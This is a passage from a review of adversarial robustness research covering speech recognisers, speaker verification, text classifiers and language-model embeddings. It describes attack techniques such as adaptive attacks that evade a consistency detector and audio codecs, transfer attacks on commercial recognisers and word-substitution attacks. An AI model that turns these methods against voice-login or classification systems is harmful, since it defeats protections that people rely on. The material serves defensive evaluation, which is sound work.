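Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, started from a recogniser whose lower part, T, turns audio into a sequence of phoneme embeddings. They froze T and trained the upper part on perturbed embeddings:

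$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{CTC}}\big(T(x)+\delta,\, y,\, \theta\big)\Big]$$

This is the direct latent perturbation already used on images, with CTC loss replacing the classification loss. The full method also makes an altered copy of each recording, for example with added noise, echo or a change of pitch. It then chooses δ in a single gradient step that raises the CTC loss while keeping the predictions for the attacked original and the attacked copy similar. Qi and colleagues expected this to produce more stable and varied perturbations.

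The recogniser was fine-tuned on 100 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection and tested on eight other collections, including recordings of meetings, talks and company earnings calls.

| Training method | Word error, LibriSpeech (clean recordings) | Average word error, eight other collections |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 3.34% | 36.47% |
| Altered audio only | 3.34% | 34.18% |
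| Adversarial training on the waveform | 3.36% | 36.24% |
| Perturbed phoneme embeddings | 3.32% | 35.18% |
| Perturbed phoneme embeddings guided by altered audio | 3.32% | 32.58% |

Altered audio alone lowered the average error by 2.3 points, phoneme perturbations alone by 1.3, and the two together by 3.9. The advantage over training on the waveform is less certain than it looks, because the eight error rates listed for waveform training average 35.0%, not 36.24%.

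These tests measured how well the recogniser copes with noise and unfamiliar kinds of speech, and none involved an adversarial attack. Earlier work had the same aim. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) added FGSM examples to the training data. Together with a second technique, this cut word errors on a noisy-speech test by a relative 23%.

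There is little reason to assume that phoneme training also makes a model resist attacks. The latent budget was 0.01, but nothing in the training limits how far a small change to the waveform can move the output of the frozen lower part. The method also has no phoneme prototypes. It perturbs embeddings where earlier training put them, without pulling them towards a centre or pushing different phonemes apart.

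Abdullah and colleagues doubted that adversarial training suits voice systems. They expected it to reduce accuracy on ordinary speech, which matters in a consumer product, but in experiments by Qi and colleagues it left that accuracy unchanged. Abdullah and colleagues also pointed to attacks that exploit the fixed signal processing before the network. If that processing gives an attacked recording almost the same features as a legitimate one, the network cannot learn to treat them differently. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested one signal-processing attack, which deletes the weakest frequencies. It did little damage to good-quality recordings unless the distortion was easy to hear.

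### Hybrid training for known speakers

A voice-login system turns a recording into a speaker embedding. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new user first records a few samples, and the system stores a reference embedding. Later it accepts a recording if its embedding is similar enough to the reference. The reference works like a prototype, except that the system creates it after training, for a person who wasn't in the training data. Face recognition has the same open-set problem.

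The main adversarial-training experiments avoided this difficulty by using a fixed list of speakers. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) found that the strongest attacks cut accuracy from 94% to 0%, and that PGD training was the best of the defences it compared. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, then tried to improve on PGD training with two losses from image research. Their attack during training maximises the sum of three terms:

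$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}}(x_{\text{adv}}, y) + L_{\text{FS}}(x, x_{\text{adv}}) + L_{\text{M}}(x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy. L_FS is the feature-scattering distance of Zhang and Wang, which measures how far a whole batch of outputs has moved. L_M comes from the attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for images in 2017, and depends on the gap between the score f_y of the true speaker and the highest score of anyone else:

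$$L_{\text{M}} = -\max\Big(0,\; f_y - \max_{j \ne y} f_j + 50\Big)$$

If the true speaker scores 12 and the nearest rival scores 8, L_M is −54. An attack that changes the scores to 9 and 11 causes an error and raises L_M to −48, but L_M can keep rising until the rival leads by 50. After ten attack steps, the network trains on the clean and attacked recordings with ordinary cross-entropy. All three terms use the class scores, so the method has no prototypes and does not act on a separate speaker embedding.

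Pal and colleagues used recordings of 251 LibriSpeech readers, training on 90% of each person's recordings and testing on the rest. The perturbation budget was 0.002 on a waveform scale from −1 to 1. Their network computes a spectrogram as its first step, and the attacks worked back through that step to change the waveform itself, so every attacked input was a real sound file.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | Margin attack, 40 steps | Feature-scattering attack, 40 steps |
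|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 9.59% | 12.37% | 77.5% |
| PGD | 97.30% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Feature scattering | 96.12% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
| Hybrid | 97.68% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

Feature scattering did poorly on its own, as it had on images once researchers used stronger attacks. A model trained with it resisted a feature-scattering attack almost perfectly but kept only a third of its accuracy under the margin attack. But combining it with cross-entropy gave the best pair of losses against PGD, and combining it with margin loss gave the best pair against the margin attack.

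The hybrid method beats PGD training by 3.3 points, or about 94 of the roughly 2,850 test recordings. That gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test recordings, although Pal and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Accuracy was fairly stable between 10 and 100 attack steps and approached zero as the attack budget grew, which is evidence against gradient masking. But every white-box attack used gradients of losses that were also used in training, and there seems to be no published retest with AutoAttack or anything comparable. Pal and colleagues left voice login, which involves speakers not seen in training, for future work.

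### Consistency over time

Training takes a lot of compute, so some researchers looked for defences that leave the recogniser unchanged. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) asked whether lessons from image defences apply to audio.

The researchers first tried to destroy perturbations by altering the input, a common idea in image research. They rounded each sample of the waveform to a multiple of 256, smoothed neighbouring samples, or halved the sampling rate. These changes worked well against attackers who ignored the defence. In a test on one-word commands, rounding cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 2.1%. But when the attacker took the alteration into account, targeted attacks on full sentences succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time, the same weakness that Athalye and colleagues had found in image defences.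 An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, failed even against attackers who ignored it, and it raised the word error rate on ordinary recordings from 27.5% to 57.6%.

Yang and colleagues then used the fact that speech, unlike a photograph, unfolds over time. The transcript of the first half of a recording should therefore match the beginning of the full transcript. In one example, the recognizer transcribed an attacked recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but transcribed its first half alone as "he goes cancer". Their detector flags a recording when the first-half transcript differs too much from the beginning of the full one.

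They measured the detector's performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording looks more inconsistent than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.93 on LibriSpeech and 0.94 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. They also tested adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knew where the detector would cut the recording reduced the AUC to 0.61, but the AUC stayed at 0.79 or above when the detector chose the cut at random. They concluded that the method resisted adaptive attacks.

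Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error because some of these adaptive attacks had failed even with no limit on the perturbation's size. An unlimited attacker should always succeed, since it can drown out the speech. They repeated the attack with a loss that rewarded transcribing the whole recording as the target sentence and the shortened one as that sentence's opening words. To handle random cuts, they optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once.

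The new attack made the recogniser output the chosen sentence and evaded the detector every time. It needed a median perturbation of 46 units on the 16-bit scale of 65,536 levels used for digital audio, only 12% more than the 41 units needed against a recogniser with no defence. *WaveGuard* later described the original adaptive tests as incomplete.

Ordinary speech is consistent over time, but an attacker can make adversarial speech consistent too by including the consistency check in the optimisation. The original attack produced inconsistent speech only because its optimisation did not require consistency.

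### Transfer attacks as a misleading test

Image researchers often use transfer attacks to check for gradient masking, since these should never do more damage than a white-box attack.

Abdullah and colleagues trained speech recognisers with the same architecture, settings, data and random seed, so the only differences came from graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run. Targeted adversarial examples computed on one recogniser almost never worked on another. A defended recogniser that withstands transferred examples may therefore be no more robust than an undefended one.

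Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the conclusion that the nature of speech prevents adversarial examples from transferring between systems. They computed examples using gradients from DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, and transferred them to commercial systems, including Microsoft's, whose workings they did not know. They blamed earlier failures on perturbations that contained only weak traces of the target phrase. Their results show that transfer is possible, but not that it happens often enough to be a routine test.

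Olivier and Raj found that whether an attack carries over depends on how the models were trained. They compared recognisers built from recurrent networks, which process audio step by step, with ones built from transformers, which compare all moments at once. They also tested wav2vec 2.0, a transformer that learns from unlabelled speech before researchers fine-tune it with transcripts. In the table, a high untargeted figure or a low targeted one means the attack carried over.

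| Model attacked | Model tested | Untargeted: errors against the true words | Targeted: errors against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, CTC | Recurrent, encoder-decoder (same encoder) | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer, CTC | Recurrent, encoder-decoder | 14.13% | 95.83% |
| Recurrent, CTC | Transformer, encoder-decoder | 34.28% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours | 80.01% | 48.15% |
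| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 84.38% | 61.11% |

Targeted adversarial examples barely transferred between models trained only on transcribed speech, even when the two models shared an encoder. They partly transferred between the wav2vec 2.0 models, which had started from the same pretrained network.

Olivier and Raj also ran an attack that needed no transcript and moved the pretrained network's embeddings as far as possible from those of the clean recording. At a noise level 20 decibels below the speech, the resulting recordings raised the word error rates of the two fine-tuned models to 82% and 96%. The larger version of wav2vec 2.0 made errors on only 10% of words. A public pretrained network therefore gives attackers a good substitute for developing attacks on any private recogniser built on it.

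Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tested untargeted attacks on newer models. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error of HuBERT, another pretrained CTC model, from 2% to as much as 19%. Perturbations computed on HuBERT raised the word error of wav2vec 2.0 to at most 12%. Whisper-small, an encoder-decoder model, had a word error of 4% on clean speech, and its word error stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of that under all four versions of the attack.

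Xie and colleagues suggest three explanations: Whisper's decoder can use context to override a corrupted sound, it was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and it takes in spectrograms while the two CTC models take in waveforms. They did not test these separately. Whisper's resistance disappears when the attacker has its weights. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) ran white-box PGD on Whisper-base, a slightly smaller version, and raised its word error rate from 5% to 38% with a budget of 0.001. The same budget raised the rate for wav2vec 2.0 from 4% to only 10%, although Whisper would have looked like the safer model if judged by transfer attacks alone.

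### Limits based on hearing

An ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit on the perturbation at every moment of a recording, but listeners notice a perturbation more easily when the recording is quiet. The same change may be inaudible during a loud vowel and obvious in the pause after it. A perturbation of 0.001 is 40 decibels quieter than a passage with an amplitude of 0.1, but only 20 decibels quieter than one with an amplitude of 0.01.

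Many speech researchers therefore limit the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the recording x with that of the perturbation δ:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

Olivier and Raj consider noise acceptable, meaning that it does not disturb understanding, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and roughly imperceptible at 30 to 40 decibels. They call both thresholds approximate. The ratio is an average over the recording, so it can fail to reflect a burst of noise in a quiet moment.

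A loud sound can hide quieter ones near it in time and pitch, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. Attackers can use this by penalising only the part of the perturbation that masking fails to hide, which matches human hearing more closely than an ordinary size penalty does. When Olivier and Raj tried such an attack, the noise was harder to hear and the success rates were almost the same as with the size penalty.

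Prescott and colleagues measured how budgets relate to sound quality using PESQ, a standard automatic estimate of how good speech sounds compared with the original. An unaltered recording scores 4.64.

| Budget | PESQ after PGD on Whisper | Word error, Whisper, PGD | Word error, Whisper, random noise | Word error, wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.64 | 5.25% | – | 3.94% |
| 0.001 | 4.12 | 38.46% | 5.21% | 10.06% |
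| 0.005 | 2.85 | 76.78% | 5.51% | 17.38% |
| 0.02 | 1.59 | 95.52% | 6.14% | 34.12% |

Perturbations of size 0.02 make the recordings sound poor, but random noise of that size hardly affects the transcript. The words are evidently still recognizable, which is all that adversarial training requires. Limits based on human hearing are meant for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, so a defender could reasonably train with a larger budget. Pal and colleagues trained with a fixed ℓ∞ budget and left attacks based on auditory masking for later work.

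### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Prescott and colleagues also tested a neural audio codec as a defence, which resembles a prototype method. The codec compresses speech by replacing each embedding with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, then repeating this several times on the remaining error. Each entry is a fixed point in latent space, but it represents a fragment of sound instead of a class. The codec then rebuilds the waveform, and this process may remove small perturbations.

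The best codec reduced Whisper's word error rate from 38.46% to 8.94% under a PGD attack that ignored the codec and had a budget of 0.001. MP3 compression reduced it only to 19.59%. A middle number of codebooks often seemed best, because very few damaged the speech and very many preserved the perturbation.

Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so an adaptive attack needs a substitute. The standard substitute treats the codec as if it returned its input unchanged. With a budget of 0.005, this attack left Whisper's word error at about 7%, but Prescott and colleagues found that it had made little progress on its own loss, so the low error was not good evidence of a strong defence. They replaced the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries that favours the close ones, and gradually shifted the weight towards the nearest until the average approached it. The new attack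 caused far more errors at low and middle settings, and the setting that had seemed best lost most of its apparent advantage. They did not tune the attack for each codec, so an attacker who did might cause even more errors.

Removing the perturbation from a speaker's voice is also hard. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks to restore the original recording and varied what those networks could learn about the attack:

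- With no knowledge of the attack, the networks weakened its effect on speaker recognition but could not restore the original, and they harmed the speech itself.
- With pairs of clean and attacked recordings to learn from, they removed most of the perturbation when a single network had generated it in one pass. Perturbations from repeated gradient steps hardly shrank.
- When the generator and the remover trained together, the remover eliminated the perturbation almost completely.

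Joint training suits people who disguise their own voices for privacy and want an authorised listener to recover the original, but an attacker has no reason to take part in it. Most of the tests above also used gradient-based perturbations, the kind that proved hardest to remove.

Those tests also feed the altered file straight into the model. Kamel and colleagues, who surveyed work up to March 2026, conclude that perturbations often fail when a loudspeaker plays them into a room, while cloned voices succeed without any access to the model. Making voice login resistant to small perturbations therefore addresses only part of the threat.

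## Prototype networks for text classification

Words are discrete, so an attacker can replace "found" with "discovered" but cannot make the small, continuous changes possible with a pixel's brightness or a recording's volume. Text therefore lacks two of the conditions that image defences rely on, continuous inputs and a gradient of the loss with respect to those inputs. Text classification still has a fixed list of labels, so a network can learn prototypes for its classes.

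### What replaces the pixel budget

Attacks on text usually swap words or characters in ways meant to preserve the meaning. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word x_i of a text x a set S(x, i) of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. The attacker may then choose any text in

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x, i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

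A sentence of ten words with five options each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions. The median review in IMDB, a standard dataset for telling positive film reviews from negative ones, has 10³¹ versions.

PGD cannot search this set, because a gradient step away from the vector for "found" almost always lands on a vector that belongs to no word. The gradient can still suggest which swaps to try. HotFlip, a white-box attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, estimates how much the loss L would change if w′ replaced w:

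$$\Delta L \approx \big(\varphi(w') - \varphi(w)\big)^\top \nabla_{\varphi(w)} L$$

Here φ(w) is the vector that represents the word w. The formula is a linear approximation, and the vectors of the two swapped words may be far apart, so the attack still has to test its best candidates on the model. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because searching for swaps at every training step would have been too slow. Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained with a fast attack on characters, but a more thorough search still fooled their models, much as PGD fools image networks trained with FGSM.

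A pixel budget also works because small changes are roughly the ones people overlook. Distances between word vectors are a poorer guide to what readers will notice. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so ordinary word vectors place them close together, although swapping one for the other reverses the meaning of a review. Conversely, a reader barely notices the zero in "fo0lish", but a model that splits text into pieces may have a single vector for "foolish" and need to build the altered word from unrelated fragments.

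Jia and colleagues therefore chose replacements using word vectors that keep opposites apart. Each word could be replaced by one of its eight nearest neighbours, if that neighbour was close enough and a language model did not give the new text a much lower probability. Even these harmless-looking swaps fooled an ordinary classifier. It correctly classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

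A simple defence would give all interchangeable words the same vector, but chains of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, those to their neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### A prototype network for text

Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, tested directly whether the robustness reported for prototype networks on images carries over to text. They revised the paper in 2024. Their network has three parts:

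1. A pretrained language model, the backbone, turns text x_j into an embedding e_j.
2. The network measures the distance d from e_j to each of Q learned prototypes P_k.
3. A final layer turns these Q distances into one score per class.

The training loss combines four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_i L_i - \lambda_s L_s$$

L_ce is cross-entropy. The others depend only on distances:

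$$L_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_k d(P_k, e_j), \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{Q}\min_j d(P_k, e_j)$$

$$L_s = \frac{2}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{k<l} d(P_k, P_l)$$

The clustering term L_c pulls each of the N training texts towards its nearest prototype. The interpretability term L_i pulls each prototype towards its nearest training text, so that a person can read that text to see what the prototype stands for. The separation term L_s is the average distance between prototypes, and it has a minus sign in the loss to encourage them to spread out.

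L_c ignores class labels, unlike the image losses. Prototypes start at random positions, and the researchers identify their classes only after training. Suppose the prototype at (2, 0) represents positive reviews and the one at (0, 2) represents negative ones. A positive review with the embedding (0.9, 1.1) lies 1.56 from the positive prototype and 1.27 from the negative one. The image losses would pull it towards the positive prototype, but L_c pulls it towards the nearer, negative one, and only cross-entropy pulls the other way.

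Sourati and colleagues used BERT, ELECTRA and the encoder of BART as backbones, all transformers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. They trained one version of each with prototypes and another with an ordinary final layer. The main datasets were IMDB, AG News (news articles in four classes) and DBPedia (Wikipedia articles in nine classes).

They used five attacks, all black-box:

- **TextFooler** ranks the words by their influence on the prediction, then replaces them with close synonyms until the answer changes.
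- **PWWS** also swaps synonyms, choosing words by their importance and by how much the best swap changes the prediction.
- **BAE** hides part of the text and asks BERT for replacements or additions that fit the context.
- **DeepWordBug** changes characters in the most important words.
- **TextBugger** combines character changes, such as added spaces and look-alike symbols, with word swaps.

### Attacks aimed at each model

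The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that an attack can alter so that the model misclassifies them. The table gives this rate for TextFooler, one of the two most effective attacks. Sourati and colleagues tried different distance functions, numbers of prototypes and loss weights, so the table shows the rate for the most robust setting and the average over all settings.

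| Backbone and dataset | Ordinary final layer | Prototypes, best setting | Prototypes, average setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 88.8% | 70.5% | 82.1% |
| BERT, DBPedia | 61.3% | 41.0% | 51.3% |
| BERT, IMDB | 99.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| BART, AG News | 76.5% | 62.2% | 76.2% |
| BART, DBPedia | 71.9% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| BART, IMDB | 100.0% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| ELECTRA, AG News | 87.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
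| ELECTRA, DBPedia | 75.3% | 35.6% | 46.5% |
| ELECTRA, IMDB | 99.3% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

With the best setting, prototype networks lowered the attack success rate in all 45 combinations of backbone, dataset and attack. Their accuracy on unaltered texts from the three datasets stayed within a percentage point of the ordinary model's.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The options allow 270 settings for each backbone, and Sourati and colleagues picked the most robust, apparently using the same attacks that they report. They ran no comparable search for the ordinary models. Across the nine rows, prototypes lowered TextFooler's success by an average of 22.8 points with the best settings but only 12.0 points with the average setting. The average setting is the fairer guide to what the architecture does without tuning, and with it prototypes still do better in 44 of the 45 combinations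 and tie in the other.

Successful attacks sometimes also had to change more words. TextFooler altered 5.0% of the words in an IMDB review to fool ordinary BERT, 7.1% to fool the average prototype setting, and 15.4% to fool the best one. But across all combinations, prototypes with average settings raised this percentage in only 31% of cases.

Some of the alterations changed a text's meaning. In one DBPedia example, TextFooler turned a sixth-century Welsh "saint" into a "street", and the network reclassified the article from a person to a place. The mistake was easy to trace because the two most influential prototypes had changed from people to places, but the altered text might have misled a reader too. Sourati and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.97 between original and altered texts, but they measured it with another language model's embeddings, which can miss changes of this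 kind.

### Fixed perturbations

In a second experiment, Sourati and colleagues attacked three other language models, kept the altered texts that fooled all three, and tested every network on this fixed set. They also trained ordinary models on altered texts, a method called adversarial augmentation. The fixed texts, which amount to transfer attacks, fooled the networks far less often than direct attacks did. Ordinary BERT correctly classified 80.7% of the TextFooler texts from AG News in the fixed set, although TextFooler succeeded 88.8% of the time when it attacked BERT directly.

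| BERT's accuracy on fixed TextFooler texts | Ordinary | Prototypes, average setting | Prototypes, best setting | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.7% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| DBPedia | 82.0% | 79.4% | 85.8% | 91.0% |
| IMDB | 85.9% | 79.2% | 86.5% | 89.2% |

With the best settings, prototypes beat the ordinary model in 93.7% of all combinations, including some from a fourth dataset, but with average settings they beat it in only 31.2%. Augmentation beat even the best prototypes in 71.2%. However, the augmented model had the advantage of training on the same kinds of altered text that appeared in the test, and Sourati and colleagues did not try it against attacks aimed at the model. Jia and colleagues found that augmentation with random swaps left accuracy at only 35.2% once an attacker could search for the worst combination of swaps.

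In every combination, at least one prototype network also beat the language models GPT-4o and Llama 3. This is weak evidence of robustness, because those models had no task-specific training and GPT-4o classified only 71.4% of the unaltered AG News articles correctly.

### Training that did not converge

When Sourati and colleagues tried to fine-tune whole backbones, training did not converge, so they froze every layer except the last. They did the same with the ordinary models to keep the comparison fair. Adv-DPNP, by contrast, trained its entire image network along with the prototypes.

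They do not explain the failure. One possible cause is that the prototypes start at random positions while the embeddings they are meant to summarise keep moving. The losses could also be unstable. Moving all embeddings and prototypes to one point would reduce the clustering and interpretability terms to zero, while the separation term can reward pushing prototypes apart indefinitely if the distance is Euclidean. Cosine distance is bounded, so trying full fine-tuning with both distances would help to tell these causes apart.

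The size of the prototypes may matter too. Each one adds 393,216 parameters, or 512 × 768, which suggests that it stores 768 numbers for each of 512 positions in a text rather than one vector for the whole text. If so, inserting a word near the start would shift every later word relative to the prototype.

Two later text classifiers build their prototypes more gradually. *Learning to Explain* (2025) clusters the embeddings of training sentences and starts each prototype at a cluster's centre. The prototype can then stay fixed or be trained further. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) alternates between finding prototypes without labels and training the classifier. Both designs would help if moving embeddings were the problem, but neither was a test of that explanation.

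Freezing most of the backbone also limits the defence. Adversarial training on images changes the whole feature extractor so that small input changes have less effect. Here, a swapped word affects most of the backbone exactly as it did before, and the prototypes can only change how the resulting features are classified.

### Tighter clusters, less robustness

In the text experiments, tighter clustering made the network easier to attack, although the image losses are based on the idea that compact, well-separated classes are harder to attack. Attacks succeeded more often when λ_c, the weight of the clustering term, was 10 than when it was 0.9. Changing the weight of the separation term made no clear difference.

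Sourati and colleagues suggest that strong clustering leaves too little variety among the embeddings. Their supporting figures are hard to interpret, because the reported spread of transformed distances between texts and prototypes is about nine times larger, rather than smaller, with the stronger clustering.

Several other explanations are possible, and the experiments do not separate them:

- The clustering term ignores labels, so strengthening it can pull a text further towards the wrong class. In that case the result doesn't contradict the image losses, which pull each input towards its own class.
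- A weight of 10 may let clustering overwhelm the classification loss. Sourati and colleagues chose that value so that the term would dominate.
- Texts in one class can be very different from one another. As Khan and colleagues argued for photographs, forcing varied examples together can erase useful distinctions.
- As on CIFAR-10, tight clusters of clean data may not limit how far an attack can move an embedding. This explains why clustering might fail to help, but not why it would do harm.

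The networks were also less robust with only two prototypes, but results were fairly stable from four to 64. Sourati and colleagues attribute the weakness to the small number of patterns that two prototypes can represent. The architecture makes this especially severe because the final layer's only input is the text's distance to each prototype. With two prototypes, it has to separate nine DBPedia classes using two numbers per text.

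### What black-box attacks can miss

Sourati and colleagues' networks are closer to the early image defences than to Adv-DPNP, because they use prototypes without adversarial training. Those image defences also looked robust until someone attacked them with better-chosen losses. Attacks such as TextFooler choose words based on changes in the model's probabilities. If prototypes make those changes less informative, the search may pick poor swaps when better ones exist. This would be the text equivalent of gradient masking, and nobody seems to have published a white-box test that could rule it out. A natural adaptive attack would use HotFlip to find swaps that move the embedding towards a wrong class's prototype, as Tramèr and colleagues did by changing pixels.

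In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked other text models, ones that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Their HotFlip attack tested 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, and they found that smaller searches could make models look more robust than they were. Adversarial training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others, but combining several kinds in training worked better.

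Newer prototype models are mostly designed for interpretability. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi et al., 2026) replaced a language model's attention mechanism with 32 prototypes per layer, which collect information from earlier words. Some came to represent concepts that a person can name, such as "woman". The model was fairly stable under rewording that preserved meaning, but this is a weaker test than an attack that searches for the most damaging wording. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes prototypes that researchers can label, amplify or remove to see how each affects the predicted words.

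### Certified defences against word swaps

Since no attack can try all 10³¹ versions of a review, Jia and colleagues trained classifiers whose answers they could prove correct for every version. Their method, interval bound propagation, finds the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of a word's allowed replacements. It then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each later activation could take. If even the worst final score gives the right class, no combination of replacements can change the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case bound.

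The box can include vectors that belong to no word. Suppose two interchangeable words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a classifier adds the two coordinates. Both words score 1, but the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the bounds run from 0 to 2. If the correct class needs a score above 0.5, the proof fails even though no real swap changes the prediction. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training a layer that rearranges the word vectors before the boxes are drawn. Without this layer, they could certify no more than 52.2% of development reviews. Shaping the latent space helped here because the training objective measured the effect of the allowed swaps.

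| Training on IMDB (convolutional network) | Accuracy under a search attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Augmentation with random swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last model's true robustness on the tested reviews lies between 74.2%, the proven lower bound, and 75.0%, its accuracy under the best attack. In exchange, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. Another 2019 paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied similar bounds to synonym and character substitutions. It also checked every allowed substitution and found weaknesses in adversarially trained models.

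Interval bounds do not work well for large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use on BERT. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that such methods do not suit models that split words into subwords. A prototype network with a BERT backbone therefore cannot use these bounds to obtain the certificate that makes prototypes attractive on images, because the bounds are too loose to show that a word swap moves the embedding only a short distance.

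Other researchers limit how strongly a network responds to its word vectors. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalised upper bounds M on the output's first derivatives. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added bounds T on the second derivatives. If δ is the change in the word vectors, output i changes by at most

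$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

For a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo into ten topics, Bouri and colleagues report that "certified robust accuracy" rose from 67.3% with the earlier method to 90.7%. Both figures measure accuracy under an attack, not the share of texts with a proof of robustness. The new figure also counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, and clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 63.3%, so the model classifies about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The older figure may cover all texts, since it is below the clean accuracy. If it does, the new method is worse by about ten percentage points. If the older figure also counts only correctly classified texts, the new method is better by about eight.

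Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box, so it can certify much larger ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete words at random, classify many shortened copies and take the most common answer. Two texts that differ in r words produce identical copies whenever all r words disappear. If each word disappears with probability ψ and the correct class wins a share μ of the copies of the original, its share for the altered text is at least

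$$\mu - 1 + \psi^r$$

With μ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.9, this is 0.54 for five substitutions and 0.48 for six, so the majority vote is safe against any five. Huang and colleagues delete a larger share of words from longer texts, which increased the median number of certified texts by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by up to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about four more substituted words.

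This certificate covers insertions and deletions too, and doesn't need a list of synonyms. But it also covers substitutions that change the correct answer, so a sentiment classifier certified against any single substitution must give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. *CluCERT* (2025) avoids this by smoothing with synonyms instead of deletions, and certified ChatGPT-3.5 using 1,000 altered copies of each input. Bouri and Saoud point out that most synonym-based guarantees assume the defender knows the attacker's list, and that a real attacker can use words that are not on it.

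## Perturbing embeddings and activations in language models

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Every calculation after the lookup is differentiable, so PGD can search for damaging changes to the vectors, and a defender can train the model on the changed vectors.

An attacker still has to enter real tokens, and the altered embedding vectors almost never correspond to any, just as some latent shifts correspond to no image. Embedding-level training therefore relies on the hope that a model that withstands altered vectors will also withstand attacks made of real tokens.

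### Early use on text classifiers

In 2017 Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow added small worst-case perturbations to a text classifier's word vectors during training. They normalised the vectors first, because the network could otherwise have made the perturbations negligible by enlarging the vectors. The method improved accuracy on ordinary text, as they had intended. They did not present it as a defence, since no attacker could enter the perturbed vectors.

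In 2019, Zhu and colleagues introduced FreeLB, which brought adversarial training to pretrained transformers. It perturbs the word vectors over several gradient steps and uses the gradients from every step to update the weights. This raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers clean accuracy.

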